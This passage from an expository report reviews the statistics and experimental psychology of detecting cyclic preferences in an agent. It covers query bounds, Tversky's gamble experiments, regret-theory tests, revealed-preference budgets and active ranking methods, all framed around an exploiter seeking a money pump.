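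Haddenhorst and colleagues reduce this to telling two biased coins apart. As the biases approach each other, the number of tosses needed grows without limit. With a 5% risk of error either way, it takes about 23,000 tosses to tell 70% from 69%, and about 2.3 million to tell 70% from 69.9% (own calculation). For some agents exactly on the boundary, any test that keeps to its stated error rates needs infinitely many queries on average.

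The situation is reversed when estimating the probabilities themselves. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong transitivity allows good estimates, with error that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n options, but that the moderate and weak conditions "do not permit meaningful estimation". An exploiter who knows only that an agent satisfies the weak condition can't use that knowledge to estimate the probabilities for pairs they have barely asked about.

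### The cost of excluding every cycle

The simplest test that Haddenhorst and colleagues describe queries each pair repeatedly until the direction of preference is clear, then checks whether the resulting tournament has a cycle. A mistake on any pair could make the result wrong, so the test divides the permitted error equally among all the pairs.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of repeats needed. If an exploiter asks about a pair N times, the probability that the observed share is too low by h or more is at most e^(−2Nh²). Setting this bound equal to the permitted error γ for that pair gives N = ln(1/γ)/(2h²), rounded up. For 100 options with margins above 0.3 and a total error of 5%, this means 64 queries per pair, or 316,800 in total. If the margins may be as small as 0.1, the exploiter needs 576 queries per pair, or about 2.85 million in total (own calculation).

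A better algorithm could not reduce this by much. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that for m options, a margin of h and a permitted total error of γ, the worst-case average number of queries is at least a constant times m²h⁻² ln(1/γ). Doubling the number of options or halving the margin therefore multiplies the bound by four, while reducing the permitted error from 5% to 0.25% only doubles it. The simple test is within a factor of about ln m of the bound, and the extra factor comes from dividing the permitted error among so many pairs.

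Haddenhorst and colleagues derive the bound from agents that have no cycle. For any such agent, they add up 1/h² over all pairs that are not neighbours in its ranking, where h is the pair's margin. The pairs with the smallest margins contribute most to the total.

The exploiter can still run a test without knowing a minimum margin, but the worst-case number of queries then grows slightly faster as the margins shrink. If the agent is split exactly 50–50 between two options that are not neighbours, the average number of queries can be infinite. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* notes that Haddenhorst and colleagues' guarantees do not cover such ties, and offers a test that does. It proves that, for any number of options, the worst-case risk of wrongly declaring an agent transitive can be calculated from the three-option case.

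Sometimes an exploiter can reveal a cycle with fewer comparisons by testing whether any option beats all the others. If none does, every option loses to at least one other. The exploiter can then start from any option, move to one that beats it, and repeat until they return to an option already visited, which completes a cycle. *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, 2021) studies how many noisy comparisons it takes to find an option that beats all the others or to establish that none exists. The number grows roughly in proportion to m, rather than m². As with reliable answers, finding such an option does not rule out cycles among the rest.

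### The cost of confirming one triple

To confirm a candidate triple, an exploiter has to settle only three pairs, however many other options there are. A total error of 5% allows each pair an error of 0.05/3, or 1/60. If the agent makes the more common choice 80% of the time on each pair, the margin is 0.3 and the formula gives ln(60)/(2 × 0.09) = 22.7, which rounds up to 23 queries per pair, or 69 altogether. At 60%, the exploiter needs 205 per pair, or 615 altogether. Excluding every cycle among 100 options at the same margins takes about 4,600 times as many queries.

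Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and exact binomial probabilities allow fewer repeats. The exploiter can reduce the number further by stopping as soon as the answers are clear enough. Haddenhorst and colleagues do this with the sequential probability ratio test, which in this setting stops when one option is far enough ahead. The required lead is ln((1 − γ)/γ) / ln((½ + h)/(½ − h)), rounded up, where γ is again the error allowed for that pair. At 80% the required lead is three wins, which takes about five queries on average. At 60% it is 11 wins, which takes about 54 queries.

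The table gives the total number of queries for all three pairs, with a total error of at most 5% (own calculation).

| Share of the more common choice | Fixed number, Hoeffding | Fixed number, exact | Sequential, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 | 15 | about 7 |
| 80% | 69 | 33 | about 15 |
| 60% | 615 | about 335 | about 161 |
| 55% | 2,457 | about 1,355 | about 612 |

The exploiter has to choose h before knowing the agent's margins. If it plans for 60% and the true figure is 80%, the sequential test stops after about 55 queries on average, while the fixed schedule uses all 615. If the true figure is closer to 50% than planned, neither method guarantees the 5% error limit.

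Allowing a 5% total error may be too lenient when most candidates are false. Of 100 candidates from the agent described at the start, about 92 are false alarms. Nearly all of these can pass only if the exploiter gets A–C wrong again, which has a probability of at most 1/60. One or two will therefore pass, along with seven or eight real cycles, so about one confirmed cycle in six could be false. A total error of 1% would reduce this to about one in 25, and the fixed number of queries at 90% would rise only from 39 to 54 (own calculation).

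### Simulated agents with four to eight options

In *Testing Coherence and Identifying Winners in Dueling Bandits*, Haddenhorst (2022) compared two versions of the transitivity test on simulated agents, one that settles every pair and one that stops once the settled pairs form a cycle or the unsettled ones can no longer create one. For each number of options, he drew 100 random agents without cycles and 100 with cycles, all with margins above 0.05. The tests assumed a margin of only 0.01, allowed a 5% error and received answers about randomly chosen pairs.

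| Options | No cycle, every pair | No cycle, early stop | Cycles, every pair | Cycles, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,346 | 4,081 | 5,075 | 3,022 |
| 5 | 12,579 | 10,502 | 13,789 | 4,371 |
| 6 | 21,014 | 17,614 | 20,374 | 4,903 |
| 7 | 33,922 | 31,064 | 35,261 | 6,203 |
| 8 | 53,275 | 48,502 | 55,728 | 7,067 |

The figures are average query counts. Neither version gave a wrong verdict in any run. With eight options, stopping early saved 9% of the queries when there was no cycle and 87% when there was one. But a random agent with eight options has about 14 cyclic triples out of 56 (own calculation), so these cycles were easy to find.

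Haddenhorst also varied the number of cycles among six options, with every pair split 60–40. The early-stopping test took an average of 25,639 queries with no cycle, 10,609 with one, 8,988 with nine and 9,063 with 28, so most of the drop came with the first cycle. Six options form only 20 triples, however, and the test could take far longer to come across a single cyclic triple in a long list.

Many of the queries in these runs resulted from assuming a margin of 0.01 when the true margin was 0.1, and from asking about random pairs. Haddenhorst also ran a version that asks only about pairs that could still affect the verdict. With an assumed margin of 0.01, it needed 10,457 queries for the six-option agent with no cycles and 9,699 for the one with nine cycles. With an assumed margin of 0.1, it needed 1,097 and 829, but the assumption then had no room for error, and the test gave the right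 verdict on the transitive agent in 97% of runs. A third version, which assumes no minimum margin, needed 5,769 and 4,564 queries. It seems a sensible choice for an exploiter who knows little about the agent.

### What a majority cycle shows

More queries reduce the effect of random error but don't show why an agent's answers vary. Suppose that before each answer, an agent picks one of three rankings at random with equal probability: ABC, BCA or CAB. Two-thirds of the time, it chooses A over B (under ABC and CAB), B over C (under ABC and BCA), and C over A (under BCA and CAB). These majorities form a cycle, although none of the rankings is cyclic. The fixed schedule would confirm this cycle in 222 queries (own calculation).

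A majority of voters can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. One person's choices can form the same kind of cycle if their ranking changes, and researchers have also fitted mixtures of rankings to language models.

In a 1969 study of choices between gambles, the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether preferences were transitive using weak stochastic transitivity. He chose this test because people often choose differently when they face the same two options again, which he thought reflected real fluctuation in how they evaluate the options. He concluded that preference "should be defined in a probabilistic fashion", as quoted in a later article by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober.

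*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends abandoning the weak condition as a model of an individual's transitive preferences, mainly because it cannot distinguish intransitive preferences from changing ones. The paper also objects that the condition treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, and that it is stricter than transitivity. Exact ties aside, it allows only complete rankings without indifference. Five options have 120 such rankings, but 154,303 transitive relations if an agent may be indifferent or have no view on some pairs.

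Regenwetter and his co-authors propose asking whether any mixture of rankings could produce the agent's choice probabilities. For three options, the answer depends on the triangle inequality. A ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three would form a cycle. In any mixture of rankings, the average number of true statements is therefore also at most two:

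P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The same limit of 2 applies to the reverse cycle. An equal mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reaches the limit exactly, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. If an agent makes each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the probabilities sum to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. If such an agent switches between fixed sets of preferences, those preferences must be cyclic at least 40% of the time (own calculation). At 60% per choice, the sum is only 1.8, so a mixture of rankings remains possible however many queries confirm the majority cycle.

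This test takes more queries than checking the majorities. With a 5% risk of error either way, a fixed schedule based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 339 queries to show that the 80% agent exceeds the limit, compared with 69 to confirm the majority cycle (own calculation). For up to five options, checking the triangle inequality on every triple is enough to tell whether a mixture of rankings could explain the answers. Larger sets need further conditions, and a full description for seven options has 87,472 inequalities. An exploiter can ignore the further conditions, because a single triple that breaks the triangle inequality rules out a mixture of rankings.

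The triangle inequality can also fail when an agent's preferences are transitive. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues, in several studies that the 2010 paper discusses, assumed that each person has fixed preferences and makes random errors, with different error rates for different pairs. An agent with the fixed ranking ABC might then be wrong 10% of the time on A–B and B–C but 40% of the time on A–C, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which breaks the triangle inequality although the agent's ranking never changes (own calculation). Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because the majority choice on each pair is the agent's true preference as long as every error rate is below 50%.

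Birnbaum and colleagues found their data consistent with people ranking the options but sometimes choosing in error, at estimated rates from a few per cent to more than 20%. The 2010 paper objects that such models treat someone who chooses A over B about half the time as making errors almost half the time, which can make people look extremely unreliable. A high error rate may be more plausible for an AI agent that samples its answers at random.

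An agent can also satisfy the triangle inequality without ever having a consistent ranking. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time, and has the reverse preferences the other 40%. The three probabilities are each 0.6 and sum to 1.8, which a mixture of rankings could also give, but the agent's preferences are always cyclic (own calculation).

Separate percentages for each pair cannot settle this because they don't show which answers the agent gave together. The exploiter could instead ask about all three pairs in one session, if the agent's preferences stay fixed that long. The agent in the example above would produce a cycle in every session. An agent that picked one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random for each session, and kept to it, would never produce one. But if the exploiter reset that second agent before each query, it would pick a new ranking each time,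 and a third of the sets of three answers would look cyclic (own calculation).

Recording whole patterns takes far more data when there are many options. For five options, the 2010 paper counts 1,023 free parameters for complete patterns, compared with ten if each pair has its own independent probability. A single triple has only eight patterns. A bigger difficulty may be that the agent tries to be consistent within a session.

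The distinction matters to an exploiter because a pump also spans several offers. If the agent keeps one ranking throughout, it will refuse at least one leg. If it picks a new ranking before each offer, it will accept each leg two-thirds of the time, though that alone doesn't guarantee a profit.

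## Designing options that are likely to produce a cycle

The search strategies described so far take the list of options as given and treat every option alike. An exploiter who knows or can guess how the agent decides may do much better by designing the options. If the guess is right, the exploiter can find a cycle in fewer than ten queries.

### An agent that ignores small differences

Suppose an agent chooses between gambles that pay a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. If the chances of winning differ by more than 2/24, it takes the gamble that is more likely to win. Otherwise, it treats the chances as equal and takes the larger prize. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to identify people who choose in roughly this way.

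| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring options differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so the agent chooses by prize and takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But A and E differ by 4/24, so it takes E over A. These five queries reveal a cycle of five options, which halving reduces to a cyclic triple in at most two more queries.

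The exploiter doesn't need to know exactly which gaps the agent ignores. If the agent ignores gaps of up to 2/24, five of the ten triples are cyclic, the most possible with five options. Three are cyclic if it ignores only gaps of 1/24 or all gaps up to 3/24, and none are if it notices every gap or ignores them all (own calculation). Offering only A, C and E would not reveal a cycle in an agent that ignores only the 1/24 gaps.

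Tversky gives the example of a car buyer who starts with the plain model at $2,089. Power steering, a radio and power brakes each add an amount that seems negligible next to the price of the car. After several more extras, the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may then prefer the plain model.

### What Tversky found

Tversky lists seven earlier experiments that tested whether people's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and found no significant violations. He thought this was partly because nobody had used a theory to construct the options. His gamble cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small gaps in probability hard to judge.

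He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by having them choose between the options in each of the four neighbouring pairs and the pair A–E, three times each. Eight students took the larger prize on at least three of the neighbouring pairs and took E over A. If all 18 had chosen at random, about three would have met both criteria (own calculation).

Those eight came back once a week for five weeks and answered each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky mixed in an equal number of questions about other gambles to make the students less likely to remember their earlier answers. The majority choices of six students violated weak stochastic transitivity, significantly so for five of them at the 5% level, and every violation was in the predicted direction. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%.

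Tversky argued that the screening has no bearing on whether a given person's preferences are cyclic. But an exploiter who approaches people who have not been screened should expect a success rate closer to six in 18 than to six in eight.

The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening questions for three sets of gambles, and 13 met the criterion on the original set. Six met it when he doubled the gaps in probability, which is about what coin-tossing would produce (own calculation). Eight met it when he cut the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to about 10 cents.

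In a second experiment, Tversky tailored the options to the participants. He asked 36 students to choose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants with more intellectual ability scored lower on the other two. Each student compared ten applicants in all 45 pairs, and Tversky used the answers to estimate the student's threshold, the largest gap in intellectual ability that the student ignored. He kept the 15 students who showed the expected pattern, sorted them into four groups by threshold and made five new applicants for each group. The gap in intellectual ability was below the group's threshold between neighbouring applicants and above it between the highest and lowest.

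In the test session, 30.7% of the triples were cyclic. Tversky's model predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting version of weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%. None of the students had realised that their preferences were cyclic, and a few denied it and asked to see Tversky's record of their choices.

Later researchers have questioned how strong this evidence is. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsider his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is still lacking. For the student quoted above,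 the three proportions for A, C and E sum to 2.15, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings, but with only 20 answers per pair the excess could easily be chance (own calculation).

### Weighing gaps unevenly

An agent can have cyclic preferences even if it takes every difference between options into account. Suppose it compares two options one attribute at a time, gives each difference a weight that grows with its size, and adds up the weights. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, some set of options will produce a cycle unless the weight is exactly proportional to the difference on every attribute. With two attributes, the agent avoids all cycles only if it weighs differences on both by the same rule, apart from a change of units.

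Psychologists have not settled whether people ignore small gaps or give them too little weight. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts of both kinds. An exploiter can target either habit, provided that the agent compares options attribute by attribute. An agent that scores each option independently and always takes the higher score never produces a cycle. Tversky expected people to compare attributes when a display presents the attributes one at a time, and to score whole options when it presents the options one at a time. An exploiter who controls the display should therefore put the options side by side.

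### Regret

Regret theory applies the same idea to uncertain payoffs. The agent compares two options in each possible state of the world and imagines how much it would regret having chosen the worse one. Suppose a wheel is equally likely to stop on red, white or blue, and one spin decides what every option pays. The pattern below comes from *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2013), with the original amounts replaced by round dollar amounts.

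| Option | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $60 | $40 |
| B | $40 | $70 | $50 |
| C | $50 | $50 | $60 |

Every option pays $53.33 on average. A pays $20 more than B on red and $10 less on each of the other colours. The same is true of B compared with C, with white in place of red, and of C compared with A, with blue in place of red. An agent that would regret missing $20 more than twice as much as missing $10 therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it would regret missing $20 less than twice as much, the cycle runs the other way. If it would regret missing $20 exactly twice as much, there is no cycle.

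In regret theory, Ψ(x, y) measures how strongly a state favours an option that gives x over one that gives y. The agent weights these values by the probability of each state and adds them up. The theory assumes that large gaps count disproportionately, so that Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z. Under this assumption, some sets of options can produce a cycle in only one direction.

*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) tested that prediction on 200 people. Each person answered 20 questions, 15 of which made up five triples, and was paid according to one question picked by a die roll. The three questions in each triple usually appeared on the same page, and people could go back and change their answers, which should have reduced careless mistakes.

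One triple consisted of a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Of the 100 people who saw it, 16 chose the £8 gamble over the £18 gamble, £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over £4. Only two produced the opposite cycle. Over all ten triples, between 14% and 29% of people gave cyclic answers. The average was 20%, with 17% in the predicted direction and 3.5% in the other (own calculation). Ninety-eight people cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the opposite direction. As in other tests that rely on the direction of cycles, unequal error rates could produce some of this imbalance.

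### A test made to measure

Loomes and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same options. Baillon and colleagues thought this might miss people whose preferences would cycle over other amounts, so they measured each of 54 students in Rotterdam before building that student's triples.

1. They looked for the amount x that made a one-third chance of x, and otherwise €11, as attractive as a one-third chance of €20, and otherwise €16. The average answer was €32.55. They then replaced the €20 with the student's own answer and repeated the step. This gave six amounts, equally spaced in value for that student, which rose on average from €20 to €89.57.
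2. They measured how much extra weight the student gave to large gaps. Of the 50 students in this analysis, 35 gave them more than proportional weight, as regret theory assumes, and 15 gave them less.
3. They combined the six amounts into 14 triples like the one with the wheel. A student who gave extra weight to large gaps should have produced a cycle on every triple.

Few answers were cyclic. The share averaged about 10% and ranged from 5.6% to 18.6% per triple. About 4% of answers cycled in the predicted direction and 6.5% in the opposite direction (own calculation). Baillon and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all the cycles were errors. Even the ten students whose weights were significantly out of proportion produced no more than three cycles each.

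The students were not answering at random, because random answers would have been cyclic 25% of the time. Something else seems to have led them to rank the options consistently, and Baillon and colleagues point to prospect theory. In that theory, the weight of a payoff depends on its rank among the payoffs of the same option, and options are not compared state by state. Prospect theory predicted 55.9% of the choices correctly, while the regret model predicted 49.6%, no better than chance. The measurements were also imprecise, since students gave the same answer to a repeated question only 73% to 80% of the time.

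The layout of the options may also matter. People tend to give a chance more weight when a display splits it into two parts, so Baillon and colleagues kept the number of states constant. This effect would confound a test of regret theory, but an exploiter who controls how offers appear could use it to produce a cycle.

### Gambles based on a paradox

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a mathematical paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. Consider three independent gambles, each with three equally likely payoffs:

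- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, and Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27, or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3, which has a total probability of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. Someone who always picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

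Butler and Pogrebna wrote ten triples modelled on this paradox and added an eleventh for comparison, which used gambles like those in earlier studies of preference reversals. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick about every pair twice. The ten triples produced cycles 26.5% of the time on average, and the comparison triple did so 6% of the time.

The triple above produced cycles 59% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second, although the average of 26.5% is about what coin-tossing would produce. If people merely picked a new ranking before every choice, at most a third of their answers could be cyclic (own calculation). Twenty-six people gave the same cycle in both rounds, compared with about three expected from 100 coin-tossers.

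Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the paradox predicts. In the first round, 59 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and nobody gave the predicted cycle. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated answers to separate cyclic preferences from mistakes. He estimated that 51% of people really had this reverse cycle. The estimates were 34% and 38% on two other triples, and the average over all eleven was 18%. He found the evidence from those three triples convincing and rejected the idea that people were choosing the option more likely to win.

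The reverse direction fits regret better, but in Birnbaum's analysis only if people compared the gambles column by column, as though one draw decided both payoffs. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that the evidence for regret-type cycles is stronger. He says he and Pogrebna had not predicted a direction, because they had also copied the order of expected values from preference-reversal gambles, which usually produce regret-type cycles.

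An exploiter can trade round a cycle in either direction, so a wrong theory can still lead to a usable cycle, but it is a poor guide to what to try next. When Butler and Pogrebna raised X's lowest payoff from £3 to £5, lowered Z's from £5 to £3 and raised Z's top prize to £30, the number of cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. They had started with the original triple because 19 of 27 people cycled on it in a small pilot, and that result predicted the main experiment better than the paradox did.

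The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Between the two rounds, participants ranked the three gambles in every triple, which forced them to be consistent. On the most productive triple, 33 people who had given the reverse cycle in the first round answered differently in the second, while only 13 switched to that cycle. An exploiter may do better to ask about pairs before asking for any ranked lists, unless it can reset the agent in between.

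### Choosing budgets in sequence

Another approach requires no theory of how the agent compares options. The exploiter repeatedly sets prices and a budget, and lets the agent buy whatever it likes. Economists say the agent reveals a preference for the bundle it buys over every other bundle it could have afforded. These revealed preferences can form a cycle, but only if the budgets overlap so that each bundle in the cycle was affordable when the agent bought another bundle in it.

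Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford devised a rule for setting the budgets, called the sequential maximum power path:

1. Choose prices and a budget, and record what the agent buys.
2. Change the prices and set the new budget to exactly what the last bundle would now cost. The agent can still afford that bundle, so if it buys something else, it reveals that it likes the new bundle at least as much.
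3. Repeat with other prices. Each bundle is then revealed to be at least as good as the one before.
4. After each purchase, work out what the newest bundle would have cost at each earlier set of prices. If it would have cost less than the budget at the time, the agent passed it over when it had money to spare, and this closes a cycle.

For example, suppose an agent takes a high price as a sign of quality and spends three-quarters of any budget on whichever of tea and coffee costs more per kilo. Tea starts at $1 and coffee at $2. With $64, the agent buys 16 kilos of tea and 24 of coffee. The exploiter then swaps the prices and sets the budget at $56, the new cost of the first bundle. The agent now buys 21 kilos of tea and 14 of coffee. This second bundle would have cost $49 at the original prices, within the $64 budget. The two purchases reveal a cycle because the agent chose each bundle when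 it could have bought the other.

A different second-round budget could easily have failed to reveal the cycle. With $40, the agent could not have afforded the first bundle, so its choice would not have shown that it preferred something else to that bundle. With $100, it would have bought a bundle that cost $87.50 at the original prices, more than its first-round budget, so its first choice would not have shown a preference over that bundle. Only second-round budgets from $56 to about $73 reveal the cycle, so an exploiter who picked one at random between $0 and $200 would succeed less than 9% of the time.

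The rule always picks the lowest budget at which the agent can still afford its previous bundle. Suppose another series of budgets, with the same starting budget and the same prices in the same order, gives the agent at least as much money at every step and reveals a cycle. If the agent never buys more of something when its budget shrinks, its last bundle under the rule contains no more of any good than its last bundle in that series, so it costs no more at the original prices. The rule therefore reveals a cycle too. This guarantee doesn't help in choosing which prices to try, and it fails for goods that the agent buys more of as it gets poorer.

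Blundell, Browning and Crawford applied the rule to survey data on household spending. They could not set the households' budgets, so they had to estimate what people would buy at each one. An exploiter who can query the agent directly can instead offer it each budget and observe what it chooses.

### How many queries a good design saves

Butler and Pogrebna's figures give a rough estimate of how many queries the designed triples save. Suppose an exploiter asks each person the three questions about a triple, and repeats them only if the answers form a cycle. Finding one person who gave the same cycle twice would take about 18 queries on the most productive triple, and about 33 averaged over the ten designed triples. It would take about 120 if people answered by tossing a coin, and about 320 on the comparison triple, although the last figure is based on a single person (own calculation). Confirming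 the cycle would take further queries in every case.

These figures assume that the exploiter can move on to another person when the answers are consistent. With only one agent to question, the exploiter has to try other designs. Running through Tversky's five gambles and Butler and Pogrebna's ten triples once takes at most 40 queries, fewer than it takes to rank 16 options. Trying them before a general search therefore adds few queries, even if none produces a cycle.

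Measuring the agent first to tailor the options is harder to justify. Tversky's adjusted applicants produced about as many cycles as his model predicted, but Baillon and colleagues, who measured much more carefully, found half as many cycles as Loomes and colleagues had found with standard gambles. The experiments differed in too many ways to show that tailoring reduced the number of cycles. Still, an exploiter with a limited number of queries would probably do better to try several ready-made designs and repeat whichever one produces a cycle.

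## Choosing the next question with a statistical model of the agent

Tversky's five gambles reveal a cycle in five queries if the agent ignores small enough differences in the chance of winning. An exploiter who assigns a probability to each kind of agent and uses every answer to choose the next question can find the cycle in three. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian experimental design, and machine-learning researchers call it active preference learning when the questions are about preferences.

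### From one answer to the next question

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used the approach to measure how strongly people dislike losses. Their procedure, DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation), has four steps:

1. List the possible agents and give each agent k a probability pₖ. These probabilities are the prior.
2. For each possible agent and each question, state the probability lₖ(a) that the agent gives answer a. This is the likelihood, and it allows for mistakes.
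3. Work out each question's expected information gain and ask the question with the highest.
4. Multiply each agent's probability by the likelihood of the answer it would have had to give, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Then return to step 3.

The expected information gain of a question Q is

EIG(Q) = Σₖ Σₐ pₖ lₖ(a) log₂ [ lₖ(a) / Σⱼ pⱼ lⱼ(a) ]

The fraction is the probability of an answer from agent k divided by the average probability of that answer over all the possible agents. The result is in bits, and a reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives one bit. The formula also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the agent's own randomness, so a question that every possible agent would answer by tossing a coin gives zero bits.

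Suppose an agent choosing between Tversky's gambles A to E takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than a threshold of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 twenty-fourths. The exploiter considers the five thresholds equally likely and expects a wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking about A and B would give an expected 0.36 bits of information about the threshold, because four of the five possible agents prefer A. Asking about A and C would give 0.51 bits, because they split three to two. If the agent takes A over C, the probabilities of thresholds 2, 3 and 4 rise from 20% to 31% each, and those of thresholds 0 and 1 fall to about 3% each (own calculation).

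No threshold's probability falls to zero, so later answers can correct a mistake. Chapman and colleagues contrast this with methods that discard part of the range after every answer. For example, if an exploiter searches for a premium by repeatedly halving an interval and the first answer is wrong, the search will stay in the wrong half however many questions follow.

### Why methods that learn a ranking miss cycles

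Suppose an exploiter is almost certain that a reliable agent prefers A to B and B to C. If a transitive model assigns a 99% chance to the agent preferring A to C, asking about that pair yields 0.08 bits of information. If another model assigns a 5% chance to the agent preferring C to A, asking yields 0.29 bits (own calculation), and a choice of C would complete a cycle. But asking about a pair to which the model assigns even odds yields 1 bit, so an exploiter who always asked the most informative question would not ask about A and C until late under either model.

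Methods that learn a ranking save queries by assuming that the answers have some structure. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, explain that a learner can recover a ranking only if the choice probabilities are consistent enough to determine one. Stronger assumptions save more queries. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, studies agents with a favourite point on a line, such as an ideal budget. On each side of that point, they like options less the further away they are. Ranking 100 options takes at least 525 queries in the worst case if any order is possible. If the exploiter knows the options' order on the line, only 2⁹⁹ rankings are single-peaked, which lowers that minimum to 99 (own calculation). Conitzer proves that the number of queries needed then grows only in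 proportion to the number of options. It grows only with the logarithm of that number if each option has a known numerical position and the agent always prefers the option nearer its favourite point. These methods use their assumptions to infer the answers to questions they don't ask, and any of those inferred answers could be wrong.

The algorithm in Ailon (2018), *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, allows for cycles and looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the agent's choices as possible. If the exploiter can solve the smaller ranking problems the algorithm produces, the final ranking has at most 1 + ε times as many contradictions as the best possible one. The number of queries grows as n times a power of log n and log(1/ε). Random questioning can do much worse, since the standard guarantee for random samples requires about as many queries as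 there are pairs to keep options within a fixed number of places of where they belong.

A ranking can meet Ailon's guarantee without revealing a cycle. Binary insertion produces such a ranking for the agent with one cyclic triple among 100 options, because the ranking contradicts only one of the agent's pairwise choices, the fewest possible.

Partway through, Ailon's algorithm divides the options into an ordered list of blocks. Any ranking contradicts at least an ε² share of all the pairs inside the large blocks. If there are any large blocks, at least one is therefore far from transitive and, by Fox and Sudakov's result, contains many cyclic triples. An exploiter could stop the algorithm at that point and ask about random batches within that block. Ailon instead samples pairs inside each block to complete the ranking, and gives every pair from two different blocks a "made up" answer that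 matches the order of the blocks.

*Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity*, by Lou, Jin and colleagues, presents Probe-Rank, which is designed for noisy answers. The algorithm assumes only weak stochastic transitivity, which still excludes majority cycles unless there are ties. In the paper's example, an agent chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only slightly more than half the time, with a margin of 2⁻¹⁰. Comparing A and C directly until the preference is clear takes on the order of a million queries. Probe-Rank asks about all three pairs in rounds, settles the two easy ones, and infers from them that the agent prefers A to C.

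With a permitted error of δ, Probe-Rank finds the correct ranking with probability at least 1 − δ. Its query count grows at most as

n Σᵢ (1/hᵢ²) [log log(1/hᵢ) + log(n/δ)]

where hᵢ is the smaller of option i's margins against its neighbours in the ranking. Margins between options further apart don't matter. Whenever Probe-Rank settles a pair, it also fills in every other result that transitivity implies, and it never asks about those pairs again. Lou and colleagues point out that this prevents any contradiction from appearing. If the agent took C over A 80% of the time, the algorithm would settle two of the three pairs and fill in the third with the wrong answer.

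Probe-Rank drops the assumption of strong transitivity partly because of how people chose between Tversky's gambles. But those choices also violate weak transitivity, which Probe-Rank still assumes.

Even when the exploiter asks about the third pair, a transitive model treats the contradiction as noise. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a majority cycle, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no model can if it gives each option a different fixed value and adds independent noise from the same distribution. If an agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, and the exploiter asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% on every pair (own calculation).

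### Models with room for a cycle

One remedy is to add a circular part to the ranking. If the agent chooses one option over another with probability p, the log-odds of that choice are ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.4 when p is 80% and 0.2 when p is 55%. An option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero for itself. The circular part is what remains of each pair's log-odds after subtracting the difference between the two options' scores. Mathematicians call this split a combinatorial Hodge decomposition.

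If an agent chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 55% of the time, the scores are 0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.4 for C. The log-odds are 1.4 for both A over B and B over C, and the score differences account for 0.4 of each. For A over C, the score difference is 0.8, but the observed log-odds are −0.2. This leaves a remainder of 1.0 on each arrow of the loop A → B → C → A (own calculation).

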